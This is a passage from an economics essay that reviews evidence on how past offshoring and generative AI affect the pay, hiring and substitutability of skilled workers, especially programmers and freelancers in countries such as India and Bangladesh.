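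Coordination costs the client another $15 an hour. The table uses the delivered-cost formula to divide the $63 the client would have spent on the American, both for an Indian freelancer who gets as much done in an hour as the American and for one who gets 70% as much done. Amounts are rounded.

| Where the $63 goes | Equally productive | 70% as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Client's saving | $27 | $12 |
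| Freelancer's gain over a local job | $10 | $14 |
| Platform's fees | $3 | $4 |
| Coordination | $15 | $21 |
| What the freelancer could have earned locally | $8 | $11 |

The client keeps the largest share when the freelancer is as productive as the American. If the freelancer needs about 1.4 hours for each hour the American would have needed, the freelancer gains slightly more than the client, but only by working those extra hours. The freelancer's rate could rise from $20 to about $46 in the first case, but only to about $28 in the second, before the client stopped saving money.

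Competition stops freelancers from charging that much. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that jobs with twice as many applicants paid about 6% less, although this may be partly because easier jobs attract more people. Since ChatGPT's release, the average number of applications for a coding job on Freelancer.com has more than doubled. If the relationship still holds, this increase alone would lower pay by about 7%, and clients would keep the difference. Even so, *The uneven potential of online platform work for human development* finds that platform work in poorer countries pays significantly more than local work, especially for people with technical skills, but also reports overwork and insecurity.

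Intermediaries that find and vet workers can take more than the platform in the example, which keeps 14% of what the client spends. Mercor began by matching Indian software developers with American start-ups. According to Contrary Research, it kept roughly 30% of the $500 a week that its first client paid, leaving about $350 for the developer. In AI training, published rates show what workers receive but not what AI developers pay intermediaries. The intermediary keeps the saving from hiring in a cheaper country if the AI developer pays the same price for an expert's hour wherever the expert lives, but the AI developer keeps at least some of it if the price varies by country.

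The route also determines who gains when the worker's currency falls. On a platform, the freelancer in Pune keeps about four-fifths of the benefit and the client gets the rest. An Indian IT firm that bills in dollars and pays salaries in rupees keeps the gain until its clients negotiate lower prices or its programmers negotiate higher salaries.

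## What earlier offshoring did to the pay of skilled workers

Most programmers in rich countries have salaried jobs, where pay changes more slowly than freelance rates. The closest precedent for them is the wave of offshoring that began in the 1990s, and economists have had time to measure its effects.

### How software work moved abroad

At first, Indian software companies mostly sold the time of programmers they flew to clients' offices, because exchanging code over long distances was slow and expensive. When the American chipmaker Texas Instruments opened a design office in Bangalore (now Bengaluru) in 1985, it had to install its own satellite link. In the 1990s the Indian government set up technology parks with shared links, and late in the decade telecoms companies laid so much undersea cable that the price of sending data collapsed.

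The year-2000 problem gave American companies an urgent reason to use those links. Many old programs stored years as two digits and would have read 00 as 1900. Programmers had to find every date in millions of lines of code, change it and test the result before a fixed deadline. The work was dull and easy to specify, and Indian firms could supply large numbers of people who knew the old programming languages it required, such as COBOL. Clients who hired Infosys or Tata Consultancy Services to fix their dates often kept the same firm to maintain the programs afterwards.

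American purchases of computer and information services from India and China grew by about 43% a year between 1995 and 2005, according to the trade data in Liu and Trefler (2017), *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*. At that rate, they became about 37 times as large over the decade. But they started from a low level, and in 2005 six developing countries, including India and China, still supplied only about 6% of America's imports of white-collar services.

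The dot-com crash then put many American programmers out of work just as offshoring was becoming visible. *H-1B increase faces stiff resistance* (Thibodeau, 2004) reported that unemployment among computer scientists and systems analysts hit 6.7% in early 2004, and that legislators in 37 states had introduced bills that could affect offshore IT work. Judging offshoring to India only by programmers' jobs and pay in those years would overstate its harm, because the crash caused some of the damage.

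### Blinder's forecast and Ozimek's check

In 2006 Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that offshoring might amount to a new industrial revolution. He guessed that 42 to 56 million American jobs, or 30–40% of the total, could move abroad, about 14 million of them in manufacturing and the rest in services. The guess was crude because it classified whole industries, so it treated a medical transcriber, whose work can easily be done abroad, the same as a nurse.

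Blinder (2009), in *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?*, replaced it with an estimate by occupation. He and a research assistant read official job descriptions for 817 occupations and asked up to three questions about each. Does the worker have to be at a particular place in the United States, as a child-care worker does? If not, does the worker have to be physically near colleagues, as a factory worker does? If so, does the whole group have to be in the United States?

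Blinder classed occupations that got a "no" to the first two questions, including programming, as highly offshorable. They held 8.2 million jobs. Another 20.7 million jobs could move abroad if the whole work group moved together. These two categories made up 22% of the 130 million jobs in the data, or 29% with the 8.8 million that he considered hard but not impossible to move. He ranked occupations within each category, scoring them higher if they needed less personal contact. Programmers got the top score of 100, systems analysts 93 and software engineers 74, and managers scored lower than the people they managed. The scores had almost no correlation with education or pay.

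Blinder admitted that his scores were subjective but argued that mechanical scoring was worse. An earlier mechanical index by the economist Lori Kletzer treated an occupation as tradable if its workers clustered in a few parts of the country. It ranked lawyers and judges just below programmers in tradability, and data-entry clerks among the hardest to move. Blinder also stressed that he was counting jobs that could move offshore, and that far fewer would.

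A decade later, Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's scores to census data on 414 occupations and found no relationship between offshorability and job growth. According to a New York Times article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), 15 of 26 highly offshorable occupations in Ozimek's data added jobs, 11 lost them, and the group as a whole lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years.

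Ozimek's explanation is that employers used the new technology to let Americans work from home. The share of workers doing so rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017, and over the last decade of that period it rose most in the occupations Blinder had scored highest. Baldwin expects these workers' jobs to be the next to go abroad. Ozimek also argues that quality matters more than price in skilled work because the product is less of a commodity. That was a fair description of 2019, but according to the commoditisation argument, AI will change this.

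Ozimek was Upwork's chief economist at the time, according to the Conference Board, a business research group, and Upwork had an obvious interest in the conclusion that remote work is good for Americans. The job counts come from the census, and anyone can check them. The report's Upwork data needs more care, because although American clients hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other single country, most of their money could still have gone abroad, as it did for mobile app development in the data that Brinatti and colleagues collected.

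The bigger limitation is that Ozimek counted jobs, not pay. Comparing job growth across occupations can also miss an effect on employment. Suppose demand for software would have raised the number of systems analysts by 40%, but offshoring cut that increase to 15%. If a typical occupation also grew by 15%, the comparison would show no effect, even though many Americans missed out on jobs.

Blinder and Alan Krueger, another Princeton economist, later looked at pay in *Alternative measures of offshorability*. They surveyed households about whether someone abroad could do their work, and had professional coders judge the answers. About a quarter of American jobs could be done from abroad, but holding one had no systematic effect on wages or on the chance of a layoff. This is some evidence that the possibility of offshoring alone had little effect on pay, but it is weaker evidence about workers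 whose employers actually moved work abroad.

### Imported parts and Danish wages

The most careful study of workers whose employers did offshore covers manufacturing. In *The Wage Effects of Offshoring*, Hummels, Jørgensen and colleagues (2013) linked Danish tax and employment registers to customs records for 1995–2006. This let them track what each firm imported, where the imports came from, and what happened to nearly everyone who had worked for it. The study defines offshoring as buying goods from abroad of a kind the firm also makes.

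Successful firms tend to import more and pay more, so a simple comparison of firms would be misleading. Hummels and colleagues therefore looked for changes in imports that had causes outside the firm. Danish firms rarely buy the same inputs as each other. If only one firm buys titanium hinges from Japan, a fall in the cost of shipping them leads that firm to import more but does not affect the others. Any resulting change in its wages relative to theirs is probably due to the imports.

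Among people who stayed in their jobs, a 10% rise in offshoring lowered the hourly wages of workers without higher education by about 0.2% and raised those of workers with higher education by about 0.3%. Exporting raised pay for both groups, so the overall effect of trade on a worker's pay depended on both how much the employer exported and how much it offshored. About 44% of the less educated workers had a net wage gain.

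The type of knowledge mattered as well as the level. Workers in occupations that rely on mathematics, social science or languages gained from offshoring. Highly educated people whose jobs involve a lot of persuasion and negotiation gained much more than others. Workers in occupations that rely on natural science and engineering were no better protected than the average factory worker, so the gain for educated workers as a whole is a poor guide to how offshoring affects engineering designers.

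Hummels and colleagues then followed everyone who had been at a firm before its imports rose, including those who left. They estimated that when a firm doubled its offshoring, less educated workers lost an average of 11.5% of a year's wages in total over five years, or a little over 2% of pay a year. For highly educated workers, the five-year total was between a loss of 1.4% and a gain of 4.9%, depending on whether pay is measured by hourly wages or annual earnings.

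Some workers had very large losses that the averages don't show. In both groups, workers who left in the year the firm's imports rose lost more than half a year's earnings over the next five years. Part of the loss may reflect who left, since leavers had been younger and slightly worse paid to begin with. But a companion study, *Offshoring, transition, and training*, found that people displaced from offshoring firms also had more trouble finding work again than other displaced workers, although they took more vocational training. One possible reason is that when a task moves abroad, the skill it required loses value at every firm in the country.

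Most of Denmark's imports came from other rich countries, so this is only indirect evidence about competition from low-paid workers abroad. It is better evidence about what happens inside a firm when it starts buying something its own staff used to make.

### American workers who changed occupation

Offshoring can lower pay even at firms that import nothing. If a factory moves abroad and its bookkeepers apply for jobs at local hospitals, the hospitals can fill their vacancies at lower pay. A study that compares bookkeepers' pay in manufacturing and health care will then find little difference, because pay has fallen in both.

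*Estimating the Impact of Trade and Offshoring on American Workers* (Ebenstein, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) combined survey data on American workers from 1984 to 2002 with figures on imports and on how many people American multinationals employed abroad. It found no significant effect on wages when exposure to trade and offshoring was measured by a worker's industry, but large effects, mostly for people doing routine work, when it was measured by occupation.

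For routine workers, a ten-percentage-point rise in their occupation's exposure to employment in low-wage countries was associated with real wages 0.7% lower over the whole period and 2.0% lower between 1997 and 2002. People who changed occupation because of trade lost 12 to 17 percentage points of pay. *Why Are American Workers Getting Poorer?*, a follow-up by three of the four economists, extended the data to 2003–2008 and again found that wages fell with offshoring to low-wage countries.

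Ebenstein and colleagues acknowledge that routine tasks are easier both to send abroad and to automate, so some of the loss they attribute to foreign workers may be due to computers. They controlled for computer use and investment but had no experiment that cleanly separated the two effects.

### Services and IT jobs

Studies of imported goods may be a poor guide to the effects on programmers, who compete with educated, low-paid workers abroad. *A sorted tale of globalization* (Liu and Trefler, 2019) is the main attempt to study that competition directly. It uses surveys in which American companies report ten types of services they buy from unrelated foreign firms, and matches each type to the occupations that provide it. Computer scientists, for example, were exposed to imports of computer services. The study followed individual workers from one March to the next between 1996 and 2007.

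Ten years of growing service imports from India and China lowered average white-collar earnings by only about 1%. The rate at which workers moved to a lower-paying occupation rose from 21% to 28%, and those who moved earned 15% less. The rate of moves to better-paying occupations also rose, from 17% to 23%. Unemployment may have risen by half a percentage point, though the estimate is imprecise, and people who lost their jobs earned 47% less.

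These figures fit together. If seven more workers in every hundred lose 15% of their earnings and half a worker more loses 47%, the average falls by about 1.3%, before counting any gains for those who moved up. The average loss was small because few people bore it, and those who did bore a lot. (The data leave out captive centres, which are not unrelated firms, so the full effect of offshoring was probably somewhat larger.)

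The earlier draft of the paper reviews the few other studies of services, most of which found that skilled workers fared better. In Britain, offshoring raised the wages of skilled workers and lowered those of unskilled workers, and imported services raised both pay and employment in occupations that, unlike programming, require a licence.

Tambe and Hitt (2012), in *Now IT's Personal*, come closest to studying the workers in question. They used a sample of profiles on a professional networking site to identify American companies with IT staff in India, and tracked those companies' American staff through the job histories of about 500,000 IT workers on a careers site. Following Blinder's scores, they counted a job as tradable if it needed little personal contact and no hands-on work with equipment in the United States. Programming is tradable by this definition, while IT sales, project management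 and running the office network are not.

In 1995 the two groups of companies had a similar mix of jobs. By 2006 the share of American IT staff in tradable jobs had fallen by 8 percentage points at companies with a captive centre in India and risen by 3 points at the others. The share of IT workers on hourly pay, most of them probably contractors, was 2–3 percentage points lower at companies with captive centres, a reduction of about one-sixth. Employers can end a contract more cheaply than a permanent job, and contractors do more of the plain programming.

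Companies that opened Indian offices might already have wanted fewer programmers. Tambe and Hitt checked this in several ways. A company's mix of jobs in 1990 poorly predicted whether it later opened an office in India. They also used the share of a company's IT staff with security clearances, since secret work has to stay in the country regardless of cost, and again found an effect at least as large.

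Their study does not measure pay, and it can't show whether any American programmer lost a job. Suppose a company has 100 IT workers, 47 of them in tradable jobs, and that share then falls to 39%. The company may have dropped eight programmers and hired eight project managers, or it may have kept all 47 and added about 20 people in other roles.

### Visa limits and hiring abroad

A company that wants to hire an Indian engineer can bring the engineer to the United States or employ them in India. According to the opening statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 108-415*, Congress raised the annual limit on H-1B visas from 65,000 to 115,000 in 1998, and later raised it again, because technology firms were short of staff. The limit dropped back to 65,000 in 2004, which let economists see what companies do when bringing engineers to the United States becomes harder.

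In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2020) linked visa records to data on American multinationals and their foreign affiliates. After the US lowered its limit on skilled-worker visas, companies that relied heavily on skilled immigrants increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27% more than companies that relied on them less, according to NBER's summary, *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). Research jobs moved abroad the most. For every visa the government refused, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad, and the most international companies hired 0.9.

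Most of the extra hiring was in India, China and Canada. Canadian engineers are not cheap, so some of these companies were evidently hiring abroad mainly to get people they could not bring into the United States. Setting up abroad is also easier for a company that already operates there, which would explain why the most international companies replaced nearly every refused worker.

The study has no estimate for American pay. Ten visa refusals at an average company lead to four jobs abroad, but the other six don't necessarily go to Americans. The company may leave them unfilled or give the work to an outside supplier, which Glennon's data do not cover. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Glennon argued that limits on skilled immigration encourage offshoring even if immigrants displace some native workers. If the $100,000 visa fee ever takes effect, the average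 could well be closer to 0.9 jobs abroad per refusal, because companies have had twenty more years to build offices in Bengaluru.

### Why the estimates differ

Put side by side, the studies of pay disagree less than their headlines suggest.

| Study | What counts as exposure | How long it follows workers | Average effect on pay | Workers who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alternative measures of offshorability* | Someone abroad could do the job | Not followed | None detectable | Not measured |
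| Hummels and colleagues | The employer imports more goods | Five years | Less educated: loss of 11.5% of a year's wages in total; highly educated: close to zero | Loss of over half a year's earnings in total |
| Ebenstein and colleagues | The occupation faces more imports or overseas employment | One year, for those who switched | Routine workers: 0.7–2.0% lower per ten points of low-wage exposure | 12–17 points lower |
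| Liu and Trefler | India and China sell more of the service the occupation provides | One year | 1% lower | 15% lower after a move down, 47% after job loss |

Much of the difference comes from how the studies define exposure. Blinder's surveys count a programmer as exposed if the job could move, even if the employer never considered moving it, and including many such people pushes the estimate towards zero. The Danish study counts only people whose own employer imported more, so it misses workers affected by offshoring at other employers, such as a hospital bookkeeper. *Offshoring and Labor Markets*, by Hummels, Munch and Xiang, sorts this literature into three waves. The first used data on industries, the second on firms and the third on individual workers, so each made it possible to distinguish people whom the previous wave had averaged together.

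The results change even more when they include people who leave their jobs. Highly educated Danes who kept their jobs gained from offshoring, but the gain in hourly wages disappears when leavers are counted. Liu and Trefler point out that large headline figures in this field nearly always describe a subset of workers. For example, Ebenstein and colleagues' loss of 12–17 points is for people who switched occupation, while Liu and Trefler read the same study as implying a loss of about 1% across all workers. The larger figure is also less secure, because it appears only with a statistical method that tries to isolate the switches caused by trade. A simple comparison of switchers in that study shows no loss. In Liu and Trefler's own data, the two methods agree.

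The length of a study also affects its results, but not in a consistent direction. Less educated Danish workers lost most in the year after the shock and much less by the fourth year, when their highly educated colleagues were ahead. A one-year study would have made both groups look worse off than they turned out to be. For people who lose their jobs, a year can be too short to show the full loss. Liu and Trefler cite an older American study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan in which displaced workers' long-term losses were as high as 25%.

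A more recent Danish study, *Offshoring, matching, and wage*, finds that firms that offshore start to demand higher skills in the occupations facing the most foreign competition, and that unproductive firms raise their requirements most. Firms become more alike in whom they employ in those jobs and what they pay. Average pay in an exposed occupation can then hold up even though less qualified applicants are no longer hired.

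### How much of this carries over to AI

The earlier wave of offshoring suggests that AI will probably affect contractors before permanent staff, and the mix of jobs before average pay. Counts of jobs by occupation, like Ozimek's, can look healthy while thousands of people take large and lasting pay cuts. If AI mainly makes offshoring cheaper, the old estimates may still be roughly the right size, because workers would still be competing with people abroad whom employers have to find, train and manage.

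They are a much worse guide to AI that does the work itself, mainly because AI capacity can grow much faster than a trained foreign workforce. Blinder noted reports that Infosys and its rivals were already short of qualified people in the 2000s and that this was pushing up pay.

Speed matters because a slow decline hurts far fewer people than a fast one of the same size. Suppose 6% of a company's programmers retire or leave each year. If offshoring reduces the number it needs by 4% a year, it can leave some vacancies unfilled and dismiss nobody. If AI reduces the number by 20% in one year, it has to dismiss 14%. Should each of them lose between 15% and 47% of their earnings, as in Liu and Trefler's data, the average loss across all the programmers who were there at the start is between 2% and 7%. It would take five years of the slower decline to remove almost as many jobs, and normal departures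 could absorb all of it. (Newcomers still suffer in the slow version, since the vacancies that disappear are the ones they would have filled.)

The losses per person could also be larger this time. A programmer whose work went to India in 2003 could move into project management or systems design, which were harder to do from a distance. Blinder scored jobs only on whether they could be done remotely. He rated doctors, judges and college teachers safest because they had to be physically present, and he assumed that no breakthrough technology would change that. He also pointed out that some jobs, such as that of a scientist at a drug company, are easy to send abroad but hard to automate. The jobs most exposed to AI agents need not be the ones that were easiest to send abroad or to automate. If agents can do design work soon after they can do coding, a displaced programmer will have fewer jobs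 to move into, and the estimated 15% loss for moving down a step will be optimistic.

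## Whether AI makes offshore workers closer substitutes for onshore ones

Earlier offshoring is a useful guide to AI's effects only if AI mostly makes it easier to hire people abroad in place of people at home. If it does, multinationals that adopt AI should recruit a larger share of their engineers in countries like India, and clients on freelance platforms should care less about who does a job and more about the price. Researchers have found signs of a small shift in this direction among platform clients. They have found none among large employers, but their test of hiring could have detected only an enormous shift.

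### Hiring at multinationals that bought Copilot

Raymond and Dillon have the best evidence on large employers. They estimate that adopting GitHub Copilot cut quarterly technical hiring by 29%, with no rise in departures, but the 95% confidence interval for the hiring effect runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. The range is wide because a scheduled contract review led only about one firm in five to adopt Copilot, so the economists had to scale up a small difference in hiring between reviewed firms and those still waiting for a review. That difference, a 7.6% fall in monthly hiring, is more certain, with an interval from about 0.5% to 14%. Reviewed firms also seem to have advertised fewer technical jobs, while their adverts stayed up no longer than before, which suggests that they wanted fewer people and weren't just struggling to find them.

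The differences between jobs are better established than the total effect. The economists had a language model read LinkedIn job descriptions and estimate how much of each role consisted of writing, testing and explaining code. The share was 47% for software engineers and 5% for design engineers, who in this sample mostly design physical products, including hardware. The combination of heavy coding and low seniority predicted where hiring would fall, but neither did alone. A year after a review, junior hiring in the four roles with the most coding had fallen by about 16% relative to junior hiring in the other four. There was no such gap in the hiring of experienced workers. At firms that adopted because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, and the share of junior technical recruits who started in coding-heavy roles dropped from 72% to 52%.

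Firms kept hiring experienced software engineers but became choosier about them. After a review, the share of these recruits with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points, and the average time since their first degree rose by 1.3 years. Hiring from outside the company fell by 13%, while internal moves did not detectably change. This fits poorly with the theory of commoditisation, because if Copilot had made experienced engineers interchangeable, employers would have had less reason to ask for more education and experience, or to favour people who already knew the company.

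One of the study's checks is weaker than it sounds. Reviews held before Copilot went on sale had no effect on hiring, but the economists could follow firms for only two quarters after those earlier reviews, and the fall they attribute to Copilot appears mainly in the third and fourth quarters. The check on accountants, whose hiring didn't fall, covers the full year and is more reassuring. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though a finding that Copilot shuts out junior programmers is hardly an advertisement.)

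### The comparison between India and home

To see whether Copilot changed where firms hire, Raymond and Dillon compared technical hiring in India with technical hiring in each firm's headquarters country, using the 4,509 firms that had at least one employee in India in 2021 or 2022. They estimate that, four quarters after a review, hiring fell by about 6% in India (95% interval from -35% to +36%) and 3% in the headquarters country (95% interval from -13% to +8%).

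These numbers show no sign of a shift to India, but they are too noisy to detect one of realistic size. In the earlier invented example, when both workers use AI, the saving from offshoring rises from 15% to 27%, so the offshore programmer's cost relative to the onshore programmer's falls by about 14%. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, offshore work rises by about a third relative to onshore work, which anyone at the company would notice. But if only a fifth of reviewed firms adopt Copilot because of the review, the average change across all reviewed firms is between 6% and 7%, about a third of one standard error. Indian hiring would have to rise by roughly 45% across reviewed firms to stand out from the noise. That would require a more than fivefold rise at the firms that adopted because of the review.

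The Indian estimate is imprecise because most firms hire there only occasionally. In an average quarter, 28% of the 4,509 firms hired any technical workers in India, compared with 87% at home. The calculation uses logs, which excludes quarters with no hires, so the Indian estimate comes from only 2,368 firms.

A second measure, the chance that a firm hires anyone at all, points the other way. After a review, the share of firms recruiting technical staff in India rose by 2.9 percentage points, while the share recruiting at home rose by 1.6 points. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, but a 2.9-point rise from a base of 28% would mean that about a tenth more firms were hiring in India. The slightly steeper slowdown there, which the economists mention cautiously, therefore deserves very little weight.

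The data also miss several ways in which work could have moved. They count only a firm's own staff, so a bank that hands a project to Infosys shows no added staff in India. Infosys isn't in the sample either, because it is limited to firms headquartered in the Americas or Europe. The economists did not test for a shift to the Philippines, Colombia or Poland. Their employment figures come from online professional profiles, which cover North America and Europe better than other regions.

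The results are also old by the standards of AI. The data stop in June 2025, and the main estimates describe the year after reviews held in 2023, so they mostly reflect what Copilot could do in 2023 and 2024. At the time, Copilot answered programmers' questions and completed code as they typed. Business versions of Claude Code and Cursor, two of its main competitors, arrived in August and October 2025. The best success rate on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software, rose from under 5% in 2023 to nearly 80% by early 2026.

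The data also don't include pay, so they would not show wage pressure that occurs without jobs moving. Raymond and Dillon point out that a hiring slowdown can itself weaken the bargaining position of people who still have jobs, because fewer other employers make them offers. That would hold down pay both in India and at home.

### What Upwork clients choose by

Siddiq and Zhang studied the buyers' side of the market. They collected the public profiles of 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022, along with the 2.26 million contracts these people won between January 2021 and March 2026. They sorted the information clients can see into four groups. Three are human capital signals: self-presentation (how freelancers describe themselves), credentials (education, past jobs and portfolios) and reputation (ratings and reviews from earlier clients). The fourth is the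 hourly rate on the profile.

For each quarter, they fitted a model that uses this information to predict how many contracts each freelancer wins. They then divided each prediction among the four groups using Shapley values, which average what each group adds to the prediction over all possible combinations of the other groups. For instance, if a freelancer is predicted to win 20% more contracts than average, 12 of those percentage points might come from reputation, 5 from credentials, 4 from self-presentation and -1 from a high price. They compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in job categories with more and less AI exposure.

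In the most exposed categories, the contribution of human capital signals fell by 7.8% relative to categories with no exposure, and the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last four quarters, to March 2026, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

Much of the 7.8% is probably a by-product of falling demand. The four contributions must add up to the predicted number of contracts, so their total had to fall when clients bought less work in the exposed categories, regardless of how clients chose freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this, but stress that price still rose. A further difficulty is that a profile also reveals the freelancer's occupation. When clients buy less translation, the model predicts fewer contracts for anyone whose profile mentions translating. This lowers the measured contribution of self-presentation and credentials, even if clients who still need a translator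 care about qualifications as much as ever.

Siddiq and Zhang's comparisons between freelancers are more convincing. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong profiles won more contracts than those with weak ones. Afterwards, that advantage shrank by 6.2% more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones, and by 10.3% more in the final four quarters. Demand also moved from the more expensive half of freelancers to the cheaper half. This shift was 3.2% over the whole period, which could easily be chance, but 7.9% and statistically significant in the final four quarters.

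That significance depends on treating each freelancer as a separate piece of evidence, but AI exposure varies only between 102 job categories. Siddiq and Zhang therefore shuffled the exposure scores among the categories 2,000 times. For the final four quarters, about 12% of the shuffles produced a price shift at least as large as the real one, and about 17% produced as large a change in the advantage of strong profiles. Only 0.5% produced both a shrinking advantage and a shift to cheaper freelancers as large as the real ones. This is fairly good evidence that the two changes happened together, but much weaker evidence for the size of either.

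The profiles also come from a single snapshot in March 2026. A freelancer who charged $40 an hour in 2022 and cut the rate to $25 in 2025 is recorded at $25 throughout. If the cut brought in more work, demand would appear to have moved to cheap freelancers even if clients were no more sensitive to price than before. Siddiq and Zhang reply that rates vary far more between freelancers (a standard deviation of about $46 an hour) than over time for the same freelancer ($8), and that rates in the snapshot closely track what people earned before ChatGPT. They rebuilt each freelancer's reputation quarter by quarter, so the snapshot affects that measure less. But people who closed their accounts before March 2026 are missing, and nobody knows whether they were mostly strong or weak freelancers.

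Siddiq and Zhang did not compare freelancers by country. Indian freelancers earn about a third of American rates for similar work, so a move towards cheaper freelancers probably favours low-wage countries. But the move could also come from clients replacing expensive Indian freelancers with cheaper Indian ones.

For technical work, the exposure scores are a bigger problem than the snapshot. They measure the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model, without additional software, could help someone finish in half the time. For several occupations, the table scales Siddiq and Zhang's average estimates in proportion to these scores.

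| Occupation | AI exposure score | Implied change in contribution of human capital signals | Implied change in contribution of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 0.800 | -7.8% | +1.1% |
| Web developers | 0.308 | -3.1% | +0.4% |
| Data scientists | 0.250 | -2.5% | +0.3% |
| Mechanical engineers | 0.186 | -1.9% | +0.3% |
| Software developers | 0.053 | -0.5% | +0.1% |
| Graphic designers | 0.000 | none | none |

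The main result is about translators, and the implied change for software developers is tiny. But a score of 0.053 is hard to believe for an occupation in which an AI assistant cut junior hiring by about 40%. If AI has also changed how clients choose programmers, the comparison wrongly treats programmers as barely affected and so understates the change across occupations. The Upwork results therefore can't show how much AI has commoditised programming.

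### When anyone can write a good application

Galdin and Silbert looked at coding jobs, and their results only partly agree. They had a language model grade applications on Freelancer.com from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one addressed the job. Before ChatGPT, a closely tailored application was a useful sign because it took time to write, and freelancers who put in more time were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Even so, the average freelancer took only a minute and a half to read the job post and reply. Clients valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring as much as a bid about $26 lower, when the average bid was $149.

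In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a tailored application with one click. Applications from the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all applications before ChatGPT, and those that freelancers spent longer on scored lower. By 2024 a high score no longer predicted that the freelancer would do the job well. Clients seem to have noticed, because the value they put on tailoring fell from $26 to $15.

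Galdin and Silbert then simulated what would happen if clients could learn nothing about ability from applications. In the simulation, clients hire the ablest fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average pay falls by 5%. Able freelancers lose out because they tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so they can't easily compete on price. Clients end up about as well off as before, since they pay less for worse work. The simulation uses data that predate ChatGPT and assumes that tailoring has lost all its value. In practice tailoring had kept more than half of its value, so the real effect through this channel is presumably smaller.

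The simulation suggests that AI pushes buyers towards price, but clients' actual choices up to July 2024 mostly don't support this. Their sensitivity to price barely changed. They relied on reputation instead, and the value of a one-standard-deviation better reputation score rose from about $28 to $46. Siddiq and Zhang, by contrast, found that reputation mattered less after ChatGPT and price mattered more. The dates explain some of the disagreement, since the shift towards cheaper freelancers on Upwork becomes clear only from April 2025, and the arithmetic of falling demand may explain some of the rest. For coding work up to mid-2024, Galdin and Silbert's evidence is better because they could see the bids and applications each client was choosing between.

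Greater reliance on reputation helps established freelancers wherever they live but hurts newcomers, who sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards. A capable beginner in Dhaka could once stand out by reading the job post carefully and responding sensibly, but now hundreds of others can appear to have done the same. Reputation is also a poor replacement for the information that applications used to provide. Galdin and Silbert estimate that what clients can see about a freelancer, apart from the application, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability. As a result, clients may well find beginners in Dhaka and Lahore more interchangeable with each other, but not closer substitutes for a freelancer in Chicago whom they already trust.

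### Offshore workers who use AI themselves

The best-known evidence that AI makes offshore workers more productive comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of customer support agents, most of them outside the United States. The agents' employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, with the largest gains among less experienced agents. It also made the agents' English more fluent, especially for those based abroad. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment on customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, interprets the earlier result as a sign that the assistant spread the habits of the best agents to weaker ones. Average customer satisfaction hardly changed.

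Better English matters more for offshoring than the 15% gain, because it should lower the coordination cost of hiring abroad, whereas an equal gain for onshore agents would cancel out the 15%. The gains varied with experience, and an experienced agent in Manila may have less to learn from the assistant than a new one in Texas. In the Alibaba experiment, AI seemed to disrupt the work of some top performers. Technical support also involves answering one customer at a time, often about a known problem, so it resembles routine testing more than software design. Large gains for beginners don't guarantee them jobs either, since firms that adopted Copilot hired fewer junior programmers.

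Higher productivity doesn't guarantee higher earnings. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025, nine of them software or web developers. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, and thirteen were in both groups. One student who builds websites had stopped writing about 40% of the code by hand. Most of the sixteen expected AI to replace someone else, such as beginners, people who don't keep their skills up to date, or freelancers in another field.

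Several described clients using AI as a bargaining tool. A freelancer who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing said that when clients offer less and she asks why, they reply, "I can do this with AI, too." The client may never try, and the threat can lower the price anyway. Another freelancer said that designers he knew used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, and that people now do it for one to three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. (Graphic design is the occupation with an exposure score of zero in the Upwork study.)

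Hasan calls this the adoption bind. Each freelancer adopts AI to stay ahead, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the job gets quicker for everyone and the price falls. If a $50 job that took ten hours now takes five, a freelancer who keeps the old price earns $10 an hour instead of $5. Once the price drops to $25, they earn $5 an hour again and need twice as many jobs to earn the same income.

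Only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly. Most of the interviewees were students, and Hasan recruited them through personal contacts and Facebook groups, so the interviews show how prices can fall but not how often they do. None of the 30 said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. They describe competing with other low-priced freelancers and with clients' own use of ChatGPT, rather than taking jobs from onshore workers. One web developer said that clients often build 60 to 70% of a project with AI and then get stuck, and that finishing it takes a fairly senior developer. If that is common, clients buy fewer hours of offshore work and have more reason to care who does it.

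### Why buyers can weigh price more without moving jobs abroad

The findings on freelancers and multinationals may differ because the two sets of buyers face different decisions. A client on Upwork already has a worldwide list of candidates and can pick a cheaper one at no extra cost. A multinational that wants to replace engineers in Chicago with engineers in Hyderabad needs managers there, access to its systems and time to pass on what the Chicago team knows. The client is also buying a small, finished piece of work that either works or doesn't, while the multinational is hiring someone who may maintain its software for ten years. After buying Copilot, such firms asked for more experience. These findings suggest that AI has made workers more interchangeable in short, self-contained jobs, but there is no good evidence yet that it has done so for experienced salaried engineers.

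The dates hardly overlap either. The Upwork shift towards cheaper freelancers is clear only in the year to March 2026, more than a year after most of the hiring by multinationals that Raymond and Dillon measured. Their results would therefore not show whether large firms responded to the same improvements in AI.

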